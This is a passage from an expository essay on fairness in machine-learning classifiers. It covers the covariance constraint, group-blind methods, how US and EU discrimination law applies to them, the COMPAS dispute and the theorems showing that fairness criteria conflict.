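Other fairness methods reorder people too. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, trained neural networks on five datasets and compared the rankings before and after applying several methods, though not the covariance constraint. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier alongside a second model that predicts the person's group from the classifier's output, reversed the order of about 11% of the pairs of women and 9% of the pairs of men in the Adult data. Zemel's method of learning a new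 representation left almost no relation between the old and new rankings within either sex. Some of this reordering may be ordinary variation between training runs. Separate cut-offs, which only change how the bank uses the scores, left the rankings unchanged.

But reordering is sometimes right. Goethals and colleagues prove that preserving the order within each group is right only if the bias in the data has not disturbed it. In their example, women are 10% less likely than equally educated men to have a high income, at every level of education. The order among women is still correct, so an employer can use a cut-off of 45% for women and 50% for men. But suppose past managers were prejudiced mainly against women with children. The scores would then rank mothers too low among women, and no single cut-off for women could correct this.

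This weakens Lipton and colleagues' objection in principle but does little to defend the covariance constraint. The constraint moves people according to how typical their features are of their group, and there is no reason to expect this to match the bias in past decisions. Post-processing does not always preserve the order of scores within a group either, because the lottery that equalized odds may require can reject someone and accept a lower-scoring member of the same group. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) argues more broadly that methods can meet their targets for groups while choosing arbitrarily which individuals benefit.

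### When the decision-maker cannot use the group

The usual defence of group-blind methods is that separate cut-offs are often impossible because applicants may not want to state their race, the organisation may have no record of it, or the law may forbid using it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives several examples of organisations without such data. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded in 2023 that a lack of reliable demographic data was a major barrier to detecting bias in AI systems. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse looks for discrimination without collecting users' protected characteristics directly.

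This is a good reply when the training records include the sensitive attribute but the decision-maker cannot use it for new cases. For example, an employer might know the sex of its past applicants from a voluntary survey but not ask new ones. It can then only choose between group-blind classifiers with and without a fairness constraint, so the greater accuracy of separate cut-offs is irrelevant. If the employer knows each applicant's sex and may lawfully use it, a group-blind classifier loses accuracy for little benefit.

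Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that guessing each applicant's group and applying that group's cut-off generally fails to equalise outcomes, because applicants whose group the model guesses wrongly get the wrong correction. Their method, FAUST, instead uses the estimated probability that an applicant belongs to each group.

Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on predictions of first-year grades for 20,649 law students and violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The blind version came close to the trade-off between error and fairness that the method achieved when it received the true group. A well-designed method can therefore lose little by being blind to the group. But both experiments predicted quantities and involved only two groups, and the results may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions about loans or jobs.

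Group-blind methods can still infer an applicant's group, which weakens the privacy argument for group-blindness. Menon and Williamson's two-model method and FAUST both calculate how likely each applicant is to belong to a given group, which an applicant who declined to state their race may have wanted to avoid. The covariance constraint does not explicitly calculate this probability, but it still leads the classifier to weight features partly by their association with the group.

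If the training data do not include the sensitive attribute, the covariance constraint cannot be used, because there is no way to calculate the covariance. One option is to use a substitute, such as a label predicted by another model. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, warns that such substitutes may not match the actual population, so that the results differ from those based on the true groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes a method that learns its own division of people into groups. It proves that the method can do worse than using the true groups only to the extent that the learned groups differ from them, but a user without data on the true groups cannot tell how large that difference is.

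## Does the method satisfy the discrimination law it was modelled on?

The method does not satisfy the law by itself. Zafar and his co-authors turned two American legal doctrines into formulas, but the formulas leave out an employer's reasons, its justification for a practice and the alternatives it turned down, all of which a court considers. The method has a legal advantage over separate cut-offs for each group, because it doesn't use anyone's sex or race when deciding. Lawyers disagree about whether using these attributes in training is lawful. Since April 2025, the US government has been trying to end most liability for disparate impact.

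The early claims were stronger than this. Zafar and colleagues wrote in 2015 that maximising accuracy under the covariance constraint "ensures compliance with a nondiscrimination policy or law", and in 2019 that the version with a limit on the loss "ensures compliance with the business necessity clause".

### Intent and stand-in features

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, prohibits employers from treating people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether a decision counts as disparate treatment therefore depends on the employer's reason for it.

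Zafar and colleagues leave out the deliberate use of stand-in features, such as postcodes, because hidden intent is hard to detect. They mention the view that disparate impact is a better way to detect it. That makes sense for a court or an auditor, but an employer that wants to discriminate won't add a covariance constraint to its own classifier.

The formal definition of disparate treatment is also sometimes stricter than the law. Title VII lets employers consider sex, religion or national origin, but never race, in the few jobs where one of these is a genuine qualification. A classifier that did so would have disparate treatment under the formal definition, even though the law allows it.

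### Disparate impact is a claim in three steps

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

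Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that wants to narrow the doctrine, sets out how a claim proceeds:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
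3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Acceptance rates matter mainly in the first step, and even there they may not be enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), most workers at an Alaska salmon cannery were nonwhite, while most in its better jobs were white. The Court held that the workers also had to identify the hiring practice that caused this imbalance. A classifier makes this easier because a worker can identify the classifier as the practice. If its features can't be analyzed separately, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice.

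An employer can therefore win a case despite very unequal acceptance rates, or lose one even though its overall rates are equal. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this favourable final result did not excuse the test. A classifier that screens applications is in the same position as that test, so it makes legal sense to measure acceptance rates at the classifier and not only at the end of the hiring process.

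### The 80% rule is a guideline for enforcement

Zafar and colleagues describe the 80% rule as an application of disparate impact and say that legal definitions of fairness often take this form. But the rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard failing it as evidence of adverse impact. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices described the rule as no more than "a rule of thumb" for the courts.

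The Guidelines allow exceptions to the 80% rule in both directions. Suppose an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio of the hiring rates is 60%, which fails the rule, but a difference this small could easily be chance. A second employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 90%, which passes, but the employer may still face a claim because the gap is about seven standard errors, and courts have treated two or three as suspicious.

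When there are more than two groups, the Guidelines compare each group's acceptance rate with that of the group with the highest rate, while the 2015 paper compares it with the rate for everyone outside the group. Suppose an employer accepts 50% of group A, 45% of group B and 38% of group C, and A makes up 10% of applicants while B and C make up 45% each. Group C's rate is 76% of group A's, which fails the Guidelines' test, but 83% of the rate for everyone outside group C, which passes the 2015 paper's test.

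The Guidelines also apply only to employment. Two of the authors' main examples are courts deciding on pretrial release and police stopping pedestrians. Both are part of the government, and the Constitution prohibits only purposeful discrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not unconstitutional just because it affects one race more than another.

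### Does a limit on the loss capture business necessity?

The second formulation minimises the covariance while keeping the training loss within a set percentage of its lowest value. This resembles the third step of a legal claim, in which a worker looks for a practice that serves the employer equally well with less impact, but the two differ in several ways.

According to Zafar and colleagues, an employer must ensure the least possible disparate impact for a given level of performance. Title VII doesn't require this. It puts the burden on the worker to prove that a better alternative exists, and the employer is liable only if it refuses to adopt that alternative.

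Training loss is also a poor measure of job performance. The Guidelines accept several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The closest to machine learning is evidence of "criterion-related" validity, which requires data showing that the test predicts important elements of work behaviour. A low loss can support a claim of validity if the labels record how well past employees did their jobs, but if they record whom managers chose to hire, it shows only that the classifier reproduces the managers' choices.

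Even with good labels, a classifier can have close to the lowest loss and still be useless. Suppose the ordinary classifier has a loss of 680 on 1,000 applicants. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of about 693, because each person adds log 2. An employer that tolerates 5% more loss would accept any classifier with a loss of up to 714. The all-zero classifier meets that limit and has zero covariance, but it uses no information about the applicants, so nobody could call it job related.

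Legal scholars have argued about whether predictive accuracy should be a defence. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), worried that almost any model would pass, because data mining is designed to predict. Pauline Kim, in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), argued that statistical correlation should not be enough and that employers should have to show their data and model are free of bias. A limit on the loss would satisfy a court that accepted accuracy as a defence, but not one that followed Kim.

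The formulation may also miss the alternative that matters under the law, because the classifier with the smallest covariance need not have the smallest gap in acceptance rates. The search covers only one type of classifier with one set of features, whereas a worker could propose a different test or a structured interview.

Finally, nobody knows how much extra loss the law would tolerate. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an alternative must work "just as well", including in cost, and that a worker cannot win if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. A strict reading leaves no room for extra loss. But a slightly higher training loss does not always mean worse decisions about new applicants, so an employer could reasonably use the formulation to generate candidate classifiers. It would then have to compare the classifiers' acceptance rates and predictions of job performance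 on separate data.

### Does training with the sensitive attribute count as disparate treatment?

Separate cut-offs are hard to defend in American hiring. The 1991 law prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, sex or the other protected traits. A classifier trained with the covariance constraint applies one formula and one cut-off to everyone, which is a real advantage. (A US bank may be unable to use either method, because federal credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans.)

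The constraint raises a legal difficulty because it changes the formula for the sake of one group. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and white candidates did much better than the rest. On the exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of black and Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the firefighters who would have been promoted sued.

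The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The ratio of pass rates on the captain exam was about 59%, far below 80%, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. Failing the 80% rule alone therefore does not entitle an employer to correct its results by race.

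Those who think constrained training is lawful point out that *Ricci* concerned people who had already taken the exam. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) argues that an employer may likewise audit a model and change it for future applicants, since nobody yet has a claim to a particular result. Her *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues more generally that taking race into account while building a model is not always disparate treatment. Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also argues that the law allows more use of race within algorithms than most people assume, for instance to decide which other information to rely on.

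On the other side, Barocas and Selbst saw *Ricci* as an obstacle to correcting biased models, because the correction itself takes account of protected groups. The Office of Legal Counsel goes much further. It considers even a neutral measure to be intentional discrimination against members of the group that loses places if the measure's purpose is to alter the racial balance. The covariance constraint fits this description well, since its only purpose is to bring the groups' average scores together, and on the census data it moved some men out of the positive class.

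The Office's view is not settled law. The authorities it cites for this point include a dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to review a selective Virginia high school's admissions policy. The policy used neutral criteria, but opponents said the school board had adopted it to change the racial mix of students. The appeals court had upheld the policy.

The argument for constrained training seems stronger when an employer adds the constraint before scoring anyone and the features the classifier rewards are relevant to the job. It is weaker when the classifier gives higher scores to applicants with long hair, as in the hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues. An employer would struggle to explain this except as a way of favouring women.

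### American law since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directs all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, adds that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift injunctions the agencies had already won.

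The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. Other agencies followed in 2026. In June, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reported a similar retreat by the Federal Trade Commission in August.

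The most important step for employers was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. The Justice Department's announcement said an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

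The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a similar rule in voting law to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But *Callais* was not about employment. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and that it binds only the agency that requested it, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The opinion cannot repeal the 1991 law or overrule *Griggs*, and workers can still bring their own lawsuits.

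The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescinding them would remove the official source of the 80% rule but would not change the statute. The EEOC has also voted to withdraw its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records.

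Employers must now decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates that decision. Former agency leaders quoted in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) call the opinion a risk to employers.

State and local rules still give employers reasons to test. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for them. California's rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and make testing for bias relevant to an employer's defence. New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, but the city sets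 no minimum for this ratio.

These rules could change too, because the 2025 order directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). For now, an employer in Illinois could be liable under state law for a classifier's unequal effects and also face a federal claim over how it corrected them.

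### European law

The European Union has similar doctrines of direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU law has no equivalent of the 80% rule. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that European courts judge disadvantage case by case, so no single threshold can replace the legal test. A limit on the loss is not enough here either, because a court would weigh the employer's aim against the harm to the group.

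EU data protection law creates a separate problem because it generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive matters, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compute a covariance with sex fairly easily but needs a specific legal basis to do the same with ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that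 use them.

The covariance constraint suits these conditions better than separate cut-offs because the company can delete the attribute after training, while separate cut-offs require it for as long as the system is in use. However, the company would have to collect the data again to check later whether acceptance rates are still equal.

### Why error rates have no direct counterpart

Neither American doctrine requires equal false positive or false negative rates. Disparate treatment concerns the reason for a decision. A disparate impact claim begins with a difference between groups in who gets the job, and the quality of the predictions matters only when the employer defends its practice. Even then, the test has to predict performance well enough, but it doesn't have to make mistakes equally often about each group.

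The Guidelines come closest in a passage that describes a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not show up in job performance. A test can meet this standard and still have unequal error rates. For example, if a third of one group and a tenth of another would do the job well, scores that reflect this accurately will usually produce different false positive rates at a shared cut-off.

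A worker might still cite unequal false negative rates in a disparate-impact claim, because courts often compare selection rates only among qualified applicants. If "qualified" meant having a positive true label, equal selection rates among the qualified would mean equal opportunity in Hardt's sense. But in court, being qualified usually means meeting requirements the employer can check in advance, such as holding a licence, while the true label depends on how well someone later does the job.

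*Ricci* offers less support than Zafar and colleagues suggest when they cite it to argue for equal error rates over equal acceptance rates. The city lost because it acted on the basis of race without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. An employer that changes a classifier to equalise error rates between races is also acting with race in mind, and it has no statute requiring equal error rates to cite in its defence.

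## Are equal error rates a good standard of fairness?

Unequal error rates are a good reason to look closely at a classifier, but equalising them is not always fair. If two groups have different base rates and a classifier has equal false positive and false negative rates for both, its positive predictions are correct more often for one group. Error rates can also differ when every risk estimate is correct and everyone faces the same cut-off. Measured error rates also depend on the labels, which in criminal justice usually record arrests rather than crimes.

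### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica accused the risk tool COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Broward County, Florida, used the tool mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the person will reoffend. The reporters then checked whether police arrested each person again within two years. Their counts give these rates:

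| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| False discovery rate | 805/2,174 = 37% | 349/854 = 41% |
| False omission rate | 532/1,522 = 35% | 461/1,600 = 29% |
| Overall error rate | 1,337/3,696 = 36% | 810/2,454 = 33% |

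ProPublica pointed to the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to be labeled low risk.

The tool's developer, Northpointe, denied any racial bias, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on predictive parity, which concerns only the people the tool labelled higher risk. Police rearrested 63% of the black defendants in this group and 59% of the white ones. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend.

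Both sides had correct figures but took them from different rows of the table, which are easy to confuse. Deborah Hellman's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, when explaining ProPublica's complaint, defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone the tool labelled positive, which is the false discovery rate. COMPAS's false discovery rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

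Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two complaints are connected. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the positive predictive value, which is one minus the false discovery rate. For any classifier,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group will reoffend but only 20 in the second. A tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 75% of its positive predictions are correct in each. In the first group it makes 30 correct positive predictions and 10 wrong ones, so the false positive rate is 10/50, or 20%. In the second it makes 12 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so the false positive rate is 4/80, or 5%. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged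 in the first group, even though the tool finds reoffenders equally well in both groups and its positive predictions are equally reliable.

In the COMPAS data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. With equal predictive values and false negative rates, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.63 times as high for black defendants. The real ratio was 1.91, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps at a higher one.

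Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% turn out to be positive.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
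- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts everyone perfectly. The reason is simple. Let a be the average score of positive people and b that of negative people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which means

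b = (1 − a) × p/(1 − p).

If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if a = 1 and b = 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which all three gaps can be small only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. In practice this leaves some room for compromise, since a lender may accept gaps of a few points.

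The theorems also imply that, when base rates differ, a classifier can avoid at most three of the five forms of disparate mistreatment unless it is right about everyone or wrong about everyone. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a classifier's false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group. Its overall error rate is then also 20% in each group, so three of the five rates are equal, but its false discovery rates are 20% in the first group and 50% in the second.

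The method of Zafar and his co-authors can constrain only the overall misclassification, false positive and false negative rates, so a user who equalises these has to accept unequal false discovery and false omission rates. If a tool had false positive and false negative rates of 35% for both races in Broward County, 66% of the black defendants it labelled higher risk would be arrested again, compared with 55% of the white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the label more seriously for black defendants.

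Bargh and colleagues used a mortgage example to show that equal error rates can also conflict with equal acceptance rates. A group's acceptance rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate. When base rates differ, a classifier can therefore equalise all three rates only if it is no more likely to accept a deserving person than an undeserving one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this to the features a classifier uses. When base rates differ, removing all information about the group from those features, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could predict the outcome.

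### How large the conflict is

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the conflict instead of asking only whether it exists. They assume that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group, and prove that

miscalibration between groups + error imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group shares.

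Each term on the left is a weighted sum of gaps. For a yes-or-no classifier, miscalibration means gaps in predictive value, and error imbalance means gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The last factor is one group's share of the people with a positive outcome minus its share of those with a negative outcome.

In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants were 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without one, a difference of about 0.116. The mean squared error of the two-way label is 0.226, so the right-hand side is about 0.026. Gaps in error rates make up 56% of this total, and gaps in predictive value, which look small in the table, make up the other 44%.

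A different tool with the same mean squared error could change this split but not the total, and a less accurate tool would have a larger total. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised error imbalance among reoffenders in the COMPAS data, that imbalance fell, but a rise in miscalibration more than offset the improvement. They conclude that better predictions help more than trading one kind of unfairness for another. That is good advice, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a smaller total does not mean that every gap is smaller.

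### Correct estimates, unequal error rates

The theorems show that the standards conflict, but not which one to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for giving up equal error rates. They think a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone, based on the benefits and harms of each decision. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain people with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime.

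Applying the same risk threshold to everyone usually produces unequal error rates between groups. Suppose everyone has a risk of either 80% or 20%, the estimates are exactly right, and the court detains everyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with 80% risk (detained) | 50 | 20 |
| People with 20% risk (released) | 50 | 80 |
| Expected false positives | 10 of 50 | 4 of 68 |
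| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Expected false negatives | 10 of 50 | 16 of 32 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

People with the same risk get the same decision, but the false positive rate is more than three times as high in group A because more of its members are high-risk. To equalize the rates, the court could release about 35 of the 50 high-risk people in A, of whom 28 would be expected to reoffend, or detain 12 more low-risk people in B, of whom about ten would not be expected to reoffend.

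Whether a court applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats people near the cut-off, but error rates also count everyone far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Even if both groups have the same base rate, error rates will be lower in the group where the features separate high and low risks better.

Corbett-Davies and Goel considered a court in Broward County that would ideally detain everyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. They estimated that it could best equalise false positive rates by using cut-offs of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper assigns these two figures the other way round, but its argument makes sense only in this order.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard. Black communities would face more crime, because the court would release some black defendants above the 25%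 risk level, and much violent crime happens between people who know each other.

They also question whether a high false positive rate shows that a tool predicts badly for a group. Their model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white ones, even though the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by blurring the black defendants' scores until the model ranked pairs of black defendants correctly only 57% of the time. This weakens the argument of Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates encourages better predictions.

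A group's false positive rate can also fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose a court wrongly detains 20 of the 100 black defendants who would not reoffend. Prosecutors then start charging another 100 low-risk black people with minor drug offences, and the court releases them all before trial. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody is better off and 100 more people face charges.

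The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar argument with coins. In his example, as *People are not coins* (2022) explains it, each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses that chance as the person's score. The people are in two rooms with different mixes of coins. The predictions are as fair as they could be, but of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden examined, they satisfy only calibration and violate the other ten, including equal error rates.

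### Replies to the objection

The most persuasive reply is that real risk estimates, unlike the known chances of a coin, depend on which features someone chose to collect. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank that used only applicants' postcodes and ignored their incomes could end up refusing creditworthy black applicants. Its scores would still be calibrated if black and white applicants from the same postcode defaulted equally often. So calibration and a single cut-off are not enough for fairness either, and Northpointe's defence does not settle the matter.

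Hellman discusses several philosophers who develop this reply. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and someone could reasonably improve it. David Grant points out that reliable borrowers from poor neighbourhoods have trouble proving their reliability, because the available evidence mostly describes their neighbours. Neither problem can arise with Hedden's coins, since there is nothing more to learn about a coin with a known chance.

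A second reply, from *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020), is that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness but does not itself constitute it. COMPAS made 1.5 false positives per false negative for black defendants and 0.76 for white ones, which could mean that its users care less about jailing innocent black people. But the ratios in the table above are 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, even though the court applies the same standard to both. An auditor who finds such a difference should therefore compare how the tool treats people near the cut-off in each group before drawing a conclusion.

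Other researchers question the assumption that people's risks are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) builds on a 2020 result by Jung and co-authors, who assumed that people take the rule into account when deciding whether to break the law. Under this assumption, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates if the evidence about offenders looks the same in both groups and so does the evidence about everyone else. Intuitively, a rule deters crime by making punishment more likely for offenders than for others, and the same standard of evidence does this best in both groups. The argument seems better suited to trials and tax audits, which judge what people have done, than to predictions of what they will do.

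Calibration has critics too. The same encyclopedia entry reports Lily Hu's argument that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every possible group, so a given score never means the same thing for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not usually consider a lack of calibration unfair in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently.

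Which errors matter also depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. A false positive harms someone if it leads to jail, but may benefit them if it leads to help with housing or addiction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for screening tests that lead to a second look, and calibration for scores that doctors interpret themselves. For detention it suggests equal false positive rates, as Zafar and colleagues do, but the objection remains that a court may then have to treat equally risky people differently.

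### When the labels are wrong

Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing error rates when the truth is known. In ProPublica's data, the "truth" is whether police arrested someone again within two years. People who committed crimes without being caught count as non-reoffenders, and the police may catch offenders in one group more often than in the other.

When arrests are used to measure crime, uneven policing can make a classifier's false positive rate look higher in the group whose offenders are arrested less often. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in each group commit a new crime, and a classifier flags 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. Its true error rates are 20% in both groups. Police then arrest 80% of the offenders in the first group but only 40% in the second, regardless of the classifier's predictions. Flagged offenders who are not arrested are counted as false positives, so the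 measured false positive rate is 30% in the first group and 42.5% in the second.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest | 60 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 18 | 34 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 30% | 42.5% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The classifier seems to treat the lightly policed group worse because many of that group's apparent false positives are offenders who were not caught. Equalising the recorded false positive rates would mean flagging more people in the heavily policed group or fewer in the lightly policed group. If white offenders in Broward County were less likely to be caught than black offenders, the true gap in false positive rates could be wider than ProPublica reported.

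Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by biased policing. But violent crime is rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

ProPublica's data also contain a processing error that raised the apparent share of people who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed. The error affects the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but comparisons that use the base rates, including those above, are less certain.

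Police stop records don't show whether the people who were not stopped were armed. Suppose officers stop 20% of unarmed black pedestrians and only the most suspicious-looking 5% of unarmed white ones. A classifier trained on these stops flags 30% of the unarmed people stopped in each group, so its false positive rates look equal. If it never flags anyone the officers would have ignored, it flags 6% of all unarmed black pedestrians but only 1.5% of all unarmed white ones. Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied the general problem in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* and proved that a classifier adjusted for fairness on data from a prejudiced policy can still carry that policy's bias.

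The stop-and-frisk experiments by Zafar and colleagues are open to this criticism. Their constraint equalised error rates among people officers had already chosen to stop, which is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat pedestrians in general.

### Preference-based fairness

Zafar, Valera and colleagues, who invented the covariance constraint, also proposed an alternative to equality. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) argues that requiring equal rates can make every group worse off. Suppose one classifier accepts 40% of both men and women, and another accepts 45% of men and 60% of women. Both groups would prefer the second, but a rule requiring equal acceptance rates forbids it.

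They measure a group's benefit by its acceptance rate, and define two standards:

- Preferred treatment: each group benefits at least as much from its own classifier as it would from any other group's.
- Preferred impact: each group benefits at least as much as it would under a given classifier with equal benefits.

The first standard comes from the economic idea of an envy-free division, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. The second comes from bargaining theory, and the equal-rates classifier is the outcome if negotiations fail.

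The benefit can also be the share of deserving people who get a good outcome, such as release for defendants who would not reoffend. Preferred impact would then allow the groups' error rates to differ, as long as neither group's rate was worse than under the equal-rates classifier. The paper that proposed preferred impact mentions this version, but its experiments use acceptance rates.

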